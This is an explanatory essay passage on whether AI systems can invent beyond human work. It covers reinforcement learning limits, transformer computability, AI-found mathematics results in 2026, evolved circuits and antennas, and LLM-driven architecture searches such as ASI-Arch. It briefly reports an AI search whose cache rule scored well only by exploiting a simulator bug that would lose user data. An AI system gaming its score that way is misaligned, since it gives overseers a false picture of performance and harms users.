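Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can extend an LLM's abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They argue that the training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

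Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The model's score is the average over all the problems.

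The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, might solve one problem in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it might solve the easier problem in 90% of attempts and never solve the harder one. Its pass@1 would rise from 6% to 45%. But in 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would still solve only one, so pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

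Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

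On a separate test of 30 competition problems, a base model solved 23 at least once and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that most of these problems had at least one sound solution. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

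Other groups have challenged the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. They found that trained models stayed ahead of their base models on some mathematics tests, even with many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some that its base model had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends a similar conclusion for training with a curriculum, which usually means working up from easier problems to harder ones.

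A curriculum that starts with easier problems could help. One common training method samples a group of answers to each problem, say eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would produce a correct answer in only about one group in 1,250. It would succeed sooner on easier problems, and the skills it gains may bring the harder ones within reach.

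Yue and colleagues blame the difficulty of exploring language. A Go player has at most 361 possible moves, while an LLM may have 150,000 possible tokens at each step. Ten moves allow about 10²⁶ sequences, while ten tokens allow about 10⁵². Training on human text makes this manageable by making the model more likely to produce sensible sentences, but it also makes the model less likely to try lines of reasoning that people have not used.

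Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a new ability. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. The base model arguably had the ability already, but succeeded too rarely for anyone to use it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even typing tokens at random would eventually produce every correct answer. So even if reinforcement learning only improves reliability, it may let a model reach results that neither people nor the model had reached before.

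Another experiment in their paper helps separate the effects of data and network design. A small model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved problems that its base model had not solved even in many attempts. The small network could evidently support the extra ability, although the reinforcement learning they tested had not produced it. This suggests that the limit came from the experience the model got from its own attempts, and there is little reason to attribute it to the transformer design.

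### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A limit in the design would be more serious, because no amount of practice could remove it. Researchers have proved that the design of transformers limits how many steps they can take in a row. A network with 100 layers performs the same 100 stages whether its text has ten words or ten thousand.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a family of circuits called TC⁰ can compute anything a transformer with realistic limits on numerical precision computes in one pass. These circuits consist of simple threshold units, much like McCulloch and Pitts's. A longer input may need more units, but the number of layers stays fixed.

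Some tasks seem to need more layers as they get longer. Suppose someone lines up five cups, gives a long list of swaps and asks for the final order. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ circuits, which have a fixed number of layers, cannot do this for lists of every length, although nobody has proved it.

The limit applies only to a single pass, and an LLM can keep track of its progress in the text it writes. Starting with the cups in the order ABCDE, it can write CBADE after a swap of the first and third, then CBEDA after a swap of the third and fifth. Each pass then performs only a small step. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that with enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This covers most of what people consider practical computation.

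Even in one pass, the limit may be too high to matter. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, halving the list each round. Ten rounds would be enough for 1,024 swaps, and 20 for more than a million. If each round took three layers, a network with 60 layers could handle a million swaps. The proof is about lists of unlimited length and does not establish the length at which failures begin.

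In practice, training usually matters more than what a network could compute in principle. A transformer may be able to do a calculation with the right weights, but gradient descent may never find them. The transformer may then fail at a task that is provably possible for it, or need far more examples than a different design would. Someone looking for a better design could reasonably care about these problems, but proofs about what transformers can compute offer little help with them.

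These proofs also don't settle Yuan Cao's objection that a model with fixed weights can only recombine what it has stored. An LLM can define a new idea in its text and reason with the definition without changing its weights. We have to look at what LLMs have produced to find out whether they come up with useful ideas this way.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers the best evidence because a computer can check a proof written in the formal language Lean. Until recently there was little to check, but on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the problem simple to explain and mathematically deep.

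AI companies choose which successes to announce, so it is hard to tell from their announcements how often a model fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses this with a fixed test. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

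Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none. Astra brought its total to five in less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts but solved two of the other problems in only one of three attempts each, so those two solutions may have been partly luck.

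Requiring proofs in Lean makes the score lower than it would be for ordinary proofs. OpenAI's written proof on unit distances took 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalise a deep result that was not yet in Lean's library. A model could make a real discovery, but the budget could run out while it was formalising the proof.

The count has risen quickly since then, and by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from one OpenAI release on 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that an unreleased model produced the manuscripts after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers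 one of those problems, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of them. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first failures. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

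About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those without a Lean proof. The most famous claims need particular caution. They include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture (a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately) and of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

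A Lean proof is strong evidence that an argument works, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. People also need to understand the argument before they can build on it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Bad writing is the simpler explanation, though the proof could also use ideas foreign to people. Researchers picked out teachable concepts for the chess grandmasters, but hardly anyone has had time to do the same for these proofs.

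Credit for some discoveries is also in dispute. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the same problem, allege that the company accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegations are true, the result would be weaker evidence that AI can go beyond human work.

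Even allowing for many errors and disputes over credit, these results make it hard to argue that LLMs can only repeat what people have written. Epoch AI notes that nobody knew a solution to any of its 68 problems as of August 2026, so no model trained before then could have learned one. Astra's five verified answers were new, though it built them from mathematics that people had developed.

But mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a model can in principle reach it by reasoning alone. Nobody can deduce from existing texts whether a new drug harms the liver. For questions like that, Silver and Sutton are right that AI needs experiments, and an LLM, like any other network design, will be limited by the experiments it can run or read about.

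### More than move 37

Solving hard problems may still fall short of original invention. Hassabis calls AlphaGo's move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box, but says "true original invention will require something more". He says an AI would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, as well as find a new strategy for Go itself.

AI may have started to choose its own questions. Infobae reports that some of the problems in OpenAI's October release were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer a question about this, so it remains a guess.

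Inventing games is hard to practise because no program can score a new game for depth and elegance, whereas AlphaGo Zero could learn from wins and losses. People could rate the games, but that raises Silver and Sutton's worry about raters again. Someone seeing the rules of Go for the first time might well have given it a low score, though players have spent centuries discovering how deep it is. A new design for a learning machine should be easier to judge, since researchers can train it and measure what it learns.

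## Machine-made designs that engineers had not thought of

Engineers can also measure how well a circuit or an antenna works, and since the 1990s they have used computers to search for better ones. Some of the resulting designs look very strange, but that alone doesn't make them alien in the strongest sense, because people may understand them perfectly well after studying them.

### Evolved hardware

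In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a chip that software can rewire, with 1,800 bits setting the wiring of a block of 100 cells. He started with 50 random strings of bits, loaded each onto the chip and played it ten half-second bursts of tone. He scored each circuit by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. A program then copied and mixed the better strings, with a few random changes, to make the next 50.

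After about 4,000 generations the circuit worked almost perfectly, with fewer than 40 cells and no clock. Engineers would normally want a clock for this task, because each cell responds within billionths of a second while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Several cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, so it must have relied on physical quirks of that piece of silicon. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later traced parts of the mechanism, but in 1999 they still did not fully understand how the circuit kept time. It is therefore a rare candidate for a design that people could not understand, though a conventional circuit with a clock would have been more dependable.

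NASA put a more useful evolved design into space in 2006, on three small satellites called Space Technology 5. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and colleagues evolved instructions for bending wire into an antenna, using a simulator to score how well each shape would send and receive signals in the required directions. The result looked like a mangled paper clip. In tests, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of a contractor's hand-designed spiral antennas. The team thought an expert would have been unlikely to produce such a shape. Nobody has a simple explanation for each bend, but standard equations predict how the whole antenna will perform.

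### Detectors and radio chips

A gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO sends laser light down two 4-kilometre arms and measures tiny changes in their lengths as a ripple in space-time passes. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a physics journal in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts, too many to optimise one by one, so the researchers simulated a grid of these parts with up to 463 adjustable numbers. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so an optimiser could change the layout by changing the numbers.

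The researchers scored each detector design on its sensitivity at 100 frequencies and penalized designs whose light was strong enough to damage the equipment. When they used fewer frequencies, they got useless designs whose sensitivity peaked exactly at the frequencies tested.

A computer search that used about 1.5 million processor-hours found more than 50 gravitational-wave detector designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for the same purpose. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector that can pick up events 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³), so it could record about 69 times as many events.

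Krenn and colleagues then worked out how several of the designs operated. Most of those they examined fed each arm from its own laser instead of splitting one beam between the two. Another design extended a known effect in which the pressure of light acts on a mirror like a spring. People were unlikely to have proposed these layouts, but physicists could explain them afterwards. Simplifying the designs to explain them sometimes made them worse, as with the neutron-star design, which lost half its sensitivity. The designs have been tested only in simulation. Some simplified versions had far too much thermal noise, so the researchers had to optimise them again with longer distances between mirrors.

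In *Nature Communications* at the end of 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras described wireless chips that are harder to explain. Their program searched for patterns of metal that guide and filter high-frequency signals on a chip. Engineers usually adjust a few standard shapes, but the program could fill or leave empty each square of a fine grid. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, patterns. A neural network predicted how each candidate would affect radio waves, quickly enough to produce a finished design in minutes. The group built and measured some of the resulting circuits.

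The layouts look random. Sengupta said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", and added that people still had to correct faulty designs. Engineers understand the physics and can calculate what any given layout will do, but they can't explain why one pattern works and a slightly different one doesn't. That gap in understanding is real, but much smaller than it would be if the chips worked by unknown principles.

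### One multiplication fewer

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (square grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications by the school method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48.

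AlphaEvolve uses LLMs to rewrite a program, scores each new version and builds on the good ones. For this problem, DeepMind gave it a program that searches for multiplication methods, and AlphaEvolve improved that program until the program found a better method, the one with 48 steps. The main score was the number of multiplications, and anyone can check the method with algebra.

Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the method also works on blocks within blocks, so the saving compounds. Applying it at five levels multiplies two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices with 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications instead of 49⁵ (about 282 million), or nearly 10% fewer.

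Mathematicians soon noticed that a 1970 method by the computer scientist Abraham Waksman needs only 46 multiplications. But it relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices, so it cannot be repeated on the blocks of a larger matrix. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's solution into a method that uses 48 multiplications and does not need complex numbers. People were evidently unlikely to find AlphaEvolve's solution by hand, since nobody had improved on 49 in this setting for 56 years, but they understood it well enough to improve it within weeks.

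### Small improvements to processors

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to a processor's cache, a small, fast store of data. When the cache is full, a rule determines what to discard. The standard rule, LRU, discards whatever has gone unused for longest. More advanced rules use predictions of which data the program will need next, and the best of them on a common set of test programs was Mockingjay, from 2022. AlphaEvolve started from Mockingjay's code, and a simulator scored each new version by how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle.

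After 18 days, the system had found a rule that made those programs run 8.0% faster than they did under LRU, compared with 7.0% for Mockingjay. On programs recorded in Google's data centres, a rule found in two days improved on LRU by 8.2%, while the best earlier rule improved on it by 2.9%. The team estimates that people took three to five times as long to develop earlier rules.

The new rules would not surprise a specialist much. In the two-day search, AlphaEvolve removed Mockingjay's main components and produced something close to SHiP, an older human design. One difference is that the new version learns each time the program asks for data, whereas SHiP learns when the data leaves the cache. Another rule took into account how a program had reached an instruction, and Gupta and colleagues note that other researchers had proposed similar ideas. Nobody had proposed these exact rules, but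 it's easy to imagine somebody doing so.

An earlier candidate seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4% because it exploited a bug in the simulator. When the rule did not store data that the processor was writing, the simulator discarded the data instead of sending it to main memory. This saved time, but on a real computer it would have lost the user's work.

In *ArchEval*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for new ideas more directly by giving four LLM-based agents 20 hardware-design tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 1.74 times the performance of the reference designs when it could test its work repeatedly in a simulator, and 1.21 times when it could not. Without a simulator, the other three agents performed worse than the reference designs. Much of the apparent design skill therefore comes from being able to test designs and keep the ones that work.

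Six of the tasks required the agents to write new mechanisms in code, and the agents made 72 submissions. Wang and colleagues counted a submission as novel if it did more than combine up to three known methods and tune them. Only one qualified, a cache rule from GPT-5.5 that chose what to discard by scrambling several addresses into a nearly random number. It performed 0.91 times as well as LRU, which discards the least recently used item, because the scrambling lost the information about recent use that LRU relies on.

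This is weaker evidence against machine invention than it sounds. GPT-5.5 wrote the novel rule without a simulator, so it had no chance to find and fix the problem. Each agent tried each task only once in each setting, another LLM judged the novelty, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Many respected human designs might fail the same test, since engineers often make progress by combining old methods. Still, none of the 48 submissions written with access to a simulator was novel, so the lack of a simulator doesn't fully explain the low count.

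Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, who wrote *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, is much more optimistic about his own system. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, he says that it was given the problems from 85 recent papers and produced workable mechanisms in 95% of 475 runs. In about half the cases it reached the paper's solution, and in most of the others it found a valid alternative. He concludes that ideas are now plentiful and that testing them is the bottleneck. But reaching a published solution, while good evidence that the system is competent, gives little reason to think it can discover designs people could not have imagined. People had also already chosen problems that were worth solving and could be solved.

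### A processor built on an idea from 1990

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, has made the most ambitious claim so far. In November 2026 it presented Frostbite, a processor it says its AI agents designed, from the instruction set to the physical layout. The company says Frostbite does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core of similar size, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*.

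Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, which are graphs of connected nodes. A rule replaces certain pairs of connected nodes with new nodes, and the program finishes when no such pairs are left. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can process them in any order, or all at once, and get the same answer. In the company's example, placing five queens on a small chessboard so that none attacks another takes 3,183 operations. The longest chain that must run in order has 262 steps, so about 12 operations can run at once on average. Frostbite can do without the extra circuits that an ordinary processor needs to find which instructions can run together.

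The agents read research papers and chose a concept. They then wrote a machine-checkable specification and a software model of the chip, which ran about 200 times faster than a circuit simulation. The model's power estimates were initially off by up to nearly 250%, but an automated process brought them within 5% of the circuit simulation. Groups of agents tried 58 changes and kept 37.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the result. Nobody has made the chip, and the company says it cannot name the core it used for comparison. The advantage was 6.02 times on the ten programs that guided the design but 3.83 times on 15 others. On those 15, it ranged from 1.15 times for a simple recursive calculation to 23.12 times for a convolution, an image-processing operation that people often run on GPUs anyway. *В 4,6 раза эффективнее обычного процессора* (2026), a Russian press report, notes that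 the largest gains came on highly parallel tasks. The comparison core was fairly simple, and Architect Labs has not yet tested Frostbite against the larger processors that run demanding software.

Even if the figures are correct, people supplied more of the design than "from scratch" suggests. The computer scientist Yves Lafont introduced interaction nets in 1990. Programmers had long been trying to run them in parallel, as in *Towards a GPU-based implementation of interaction nets* (2014) and *A Simple Parallel Implementation of Interaction Nets in Haskell* (2015). Newcomer's *SCOOP* reports that Tendrils Compute, a start-up in Cambridge, England, is betting on general-purpose chips that use them. The company is also developing the programming language that Frostbite uses. The Architect Labs team chose the target programs and the scoring criteria, according to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*.

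An idle part of the chip can take work from a busy neighbour, a behaviour that Tom's Hardware reports "was never specified by any human". Programmers have known this technique as work stealing since the 1990s. The agents may well have combined these ideas in a way that nobody else had, which would be impressive engineering. But people had already thought of the central idea and were trying to turn it into chips.

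### Searching for intelligence in the same way

Krenn and colleagues expect such searches to succeed where the range of possible designs is enormous, the simulator is reliable and reasonably fast, and the objective is well defined. Nearly all of these cases meet those conditions. In each case, people also decided what the search could vary, such as the bends in a wire, the squares of metal on a chip or the rule for emptying a cache.

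People searching for a better learning machine have an advantage over designers of detectors and processors because an artificial network is software. They can train and test the network itself instead of relying on a simulator that might leave out thermal noise or fail to save data. The difficulty is how long the tests can take. Thompson's search tested about 200,000 circuits at five seconds each, which took less than two weeks. If each test were a three-month training run, 200,000 tests run one after another would take 50,000 years.

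Small training runs are much faster but, as with Clune's plan, they can make a good design look like a failure. Suppose one design starts with an error of 3.0 that shrinks by 5% with every tenfold increase in computation, and another starts at 3.2 but shrinks by 8%. The second looks worse in a small test, but the two are about equal with 100 times the computation. With 1,000 times, the second has an error of 2.49 and the first 2.57. Gupta and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, since some cache rules did well in short simulations but not in longer ones.

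Some kinds of AI have a clear score. Researchers can train two networks on the same text and compare how well they predict the next word. That would be a good way to find a better language model, but it might miss the kind of system that Byrnes and Sutton want, which would learn mainly from its own experience. General ability is harder to score, because a search could exploit any fixed set of tests, much as the detector search exploited the gaps between frequencies. Testing on tasks not used in the search helps, which is why Frostbite's 3.83 is more believable than its 6.02.

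People would not have to exclude alien designs in advance, because an ordinary programming language can express any learning method a computer can run. In practice, slow testing pushes searches back towards human work. The ArchAgent team tried starting from simple cache rules such as LRU, but settled on Mockingjay, a good human design, because simulations were slow and starting from it gave faster progress. They also think slow tests leave less opportunity to try risky ideas. Full-scale tests of AI designs are far slower than tests of cache rules, so searches for new kinds of AI will probably stay even closer to what people have already built, unless someone finds a quick test that reliably predicts how a design will perform at large scale.

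## What AI systems produce when they design AI systems

Researchers have often used computers to search for better learning machines, and in the latest searches LLMs write the candidate designs. Some of these designs beat what people had built. But most are new arrangements of familiar parts, and their advantage tends to shrink in larger networks and on tests not used in the search.

### From lists of options to basic arithmetic

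In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to design others. It chose settings such as the number and size of the filters in each layer, and its reward depended on how accurately the finished network recognised images. The search trained 12,800 networks. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) points out that most later methods reduced the computation needed for the search but still chose among options that people had listed.

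Esteban Real and colleagues at Google removed most of that list in 2020. Their system, AutoML-Zero, built whole learning programs from basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix. One part of each program set up its memory, another made predictions, and a third updated the memory using the right answer. The search started from empty programs, changed them at random and copied the better ones. On small image problems, it found a network with a hidden layer that learned by backpropagation. It later added refinements that people had also invented, such as averaging the weights over time.

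AutoML-Zero's search started with almost no human design and ended up with a familiar one. This is only weak evidence that AI will go on using neural networks, because the operations that Real and colleagues supplied suit neural networks well. Even for a simple task, as few as one program in a trillion may work, so the search could only handle tiny problems.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

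The best candidate for a new mechanism designed by a machine is a reinforcement learning rule that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025. People normally write such rules. One example is temporal-difference learning, in which a program moves its estimate of future reward towards the reward it has just received plus its next estimate.

Oh and colleagues used a neural network as the learning rule. Many learning programs, called agents, played video games. Each agent chose actions and also produced lists of numbers with no predefined meaning. The rule network took in a stretch of play, including the rewards, and calculated targets for the agent's outputs. The agent then adjusted its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. An outer process used gradient descent to change the rule network's weights so that agents trained with it would earn more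 reward.

The rule discovered using 57 Atari games beat the best human-designed rules on those games and on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that were not used in the search. The researchers found that the extra numbers often changed sharply just before a large reward or a change in the agent's behaviour. People can therefore explain part of what the rule does, but they didn't write it and can't state all of it in a few lines.

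The search worked partly because Oh and colleagues had fixed so much in advance. The agents were ordinary neural networks that learned by gradient descent and estimated the value of each action in the usual way. The form of the rule was also fixed, so the outer process could calculate how every weight in the rule should change. A search over written programs usually gets only a score for each program, which gives much less guidance on what to try next. The clear reward in games also helped. A rule that is excellent for games may be of little use for training an LLM on text, and the *Nature* results do not show whether it would be useful there.

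### Inside ASI-Arch

LLMs have made it practical to search through written designs because they can produce working code. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how ASI-Arch, which ran 1,773 experiments on one family of networks, carried out such a search.

In each round, an LLM receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and notes on earlier experiments. It writes a new design in code and gives a reason to expect it to work. Other LLM calls reject proposals too similar to old ones and check the code for mistakes. The system then trains a small network, repairs the code if it crashes, and scores the result. Another LLM compares the design with closely related ones and records what seems to have helped in notes for the next round.

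Human assumptions enter at nearly every step, beginning with the starting design, DeltaNet. People designed it as an alternative to the transformer, replacing ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory, a matrix M. After each word, DeltaNet updates M to M + b(v − Mk)kᵀ. Here k is a list of numbers that acts as a label, v is the content to store under that label, Mk is what the memory currently returns for it, and b sets the size of the correction. For example, if k has length 1, v is 2, b is 0.5, and the memory currently returns 1, it will return 1.5 after the update.

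The LLM had to make bold changes while keeping the layer's inputs and outputs the same. It also had to avoid any method whose computation grows with the square of the text's length, which rules out ordinary attention. The system drew on about 150 notes from roughly 100 papers on designs like DeltaNet. It trained every candidate the same way, to predict the next word.

The score was the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. Two came from improvements over DeltaNet, one in training error and one in test results, with large improvements scaled down so that neither could dominate. The third came from an LLM's rating of qualities such as elegance, efficiency and novelty on a scale from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues set DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, an improved version that people had designed, at 10, so the LLM could not rate a machine's design above an existing human one.

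A safety check creates a similar problem. The system discards any candidate whose training error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because the code has probably let the network see the word it is meant to predict. The check is sensible, since such bugs are common and real improvements that large are rare, but it would discard those improvements too. DeltaNet's error in the small trials was 4.57, so the cut-off was about 4.12. The lowest error among the 105 selected designs was about 4.31.

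### How much of the gain survives

Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 (76%) beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks in trials with 20 million weights, so beating DeltaNet at this size was not very hard. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The best of these averaged 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet over 14 tests, compared with 0.34 points higher for Mamba2, a strong human design.

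Some of the 14 tests had guided the search. Seven tests appear at every network size, so readers can track the best design's advantage as the networks grow and compare it with the result on six tests that the search had not used.

| Network and tests | DeltaNet | Best machine design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights, seven familiar tests | 36.23 | 39.37 | 3.14 |
| 340 million weights, same seven | 41.16 | 44.02 | 2.86 |
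| 1.3 billion weights, same seven | 57.23 | 58.67 | 1.44 |
| 1.3 billion weights, six new tests | 44.74 | 44.99 | 0.25 |

The gain halves between the two larger sizes and almost disappears on the new tests. The other finalists' gains shrank a little less. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the familiar tests and 0.29 on the new ones. Mamba2 did slightly worse than DeltaNet on the new tests. The designs are probably better than DeltaNet, but by much less than the headline result.

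Choosing winners from many trials exaggerates gains even if nobody makes a mistake. If 150 designs are equally good and luck typically moves each score by half a point, the highest score will be about 1.3 points above the average. Training the winners again at a larger size, as Xu and colleagues did, removes much of this effect. But luck may still affect how the five finalists rank, since the one with the best overall score came third on the new tests.

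The two human designs show that such small differences are unstable. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.94 points higher than DeltaNet when both had 340 million weights but 0.58 points lower when both had 1.3 billion, mostly because it did badly on one test of yes-or-no questions.

The finalists also trained more slowly than DeltaNet, processing between 3,426 and 4,168 tokens a second compared with its 5,063, and used at least 40% more memory. In the time it took to train a finalist, DeltaNet could have been trained on 21% to 48% more text. Xu and colleagues compared the designs after training on the same amount of text, and some or all of the finalists' advantage could disappear if they compared them after the same amount of training time.

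The ideas behind the designs carried over to other families. The system summarised what had worked and applied it to three other human designs with 340 million weights. It improved Mamba2 by 0.35 points, HGRN2 by 0.14, and GLA, the closest relative of DeltaNet, by 2.05.

### New mechanisms or new arrangements

All five ASI-Arch finalists send information along several parallel routes, such as one for nearby words and one for distant words, and use learned gates to set how much each route contributes. In the best one, opening one route doesn't reduce the others, so all of them can stay open at once. People had used gates and parallel routes for decades, but apparently not in these exact arrangements.

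Xu and colleagues used an LLM to trace each design component to its source. Across all 1,773 designs, it attributed 51.7% of the ideas to the human literature, 38.2% to the system's own experiments and 10.1% to original thought. Among the 105 selected designs, it attributed only 6.6% to original thought. An LLM's opinion about where an idea came from is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the selected designs, which mostly used gates and convolutions and rarely used the more exotic ideas the system also tried, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

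*Language Modeling by Language Models*, by Cheng, Clark and Richardson, describes Genesys, an earlier system from the Allen Institute for AI with a library of 297 papers on language models. Genesys split each design into a tree of smaller units so that LLM agents could replace one unit at a time. LLM reviewers criticised each proposal before the system built it. Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them at sizes from 14 million to 350 million weights, with fewer designs trained at each larger size.

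The best Genesys designs beat models such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine common tests. This is weak evidence that they are better, because a design no better than its rival would win at least six of nine independent tests about a quarter of the time, and these were the best of more than a thousand designs. Cheng and colleagues required every design to be a block that takes in a list of numbers for each word, returns a list of the same size, and can be trained by gradient descent. Genesys could therefore find a better layer for a language model, but not a replacement for the language model itself.

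Meta built separate systems for arranging known parts and for inventing new ones. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRA-Compose, in which 11 LLM agents had 24 hours to arrange standard layers. The agents tested candidates with a few million weights, and the researchers built larger versions of the best. This produced 14 designs, some of them transformers and others mixtures of transformer and Mamba layers. With a billion weights, the best transformer was 2.4% more accurate than Meta's Llama 3.2, and the best mixture was 3.8% more accurate than Llama 3.2.

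In the other system, AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new forms of attention for long texts. Their best results were 2.3% below the human record on matching documents and 2.6% below it on classifying text. One agent beat the best published result on a benchmark for training a small language model within a fixed time, but that benchmark rewards good engineering as well as new designs. So Meta's agents surpassed a human baseline by rearranging layers and came close to the human best when they had to write the attention mechanism. This comparison is rough because the two baselines differ.

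An AI system that starts without a human design doesn't necessarily produce a more unfamiliar one. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, gave their system, HypoExplore, only a general research direction. Its starting network correctly classified 18.91% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, where guessing gets 10%. The system kept a list of hypotheses about what helps, adjusted its confidence in each after every experiment, and eventually reached 94.11%. The winning network shares information through a small set of learned vectors that cover the whole picture, and image transformers had already used learned vectors in a similar way.

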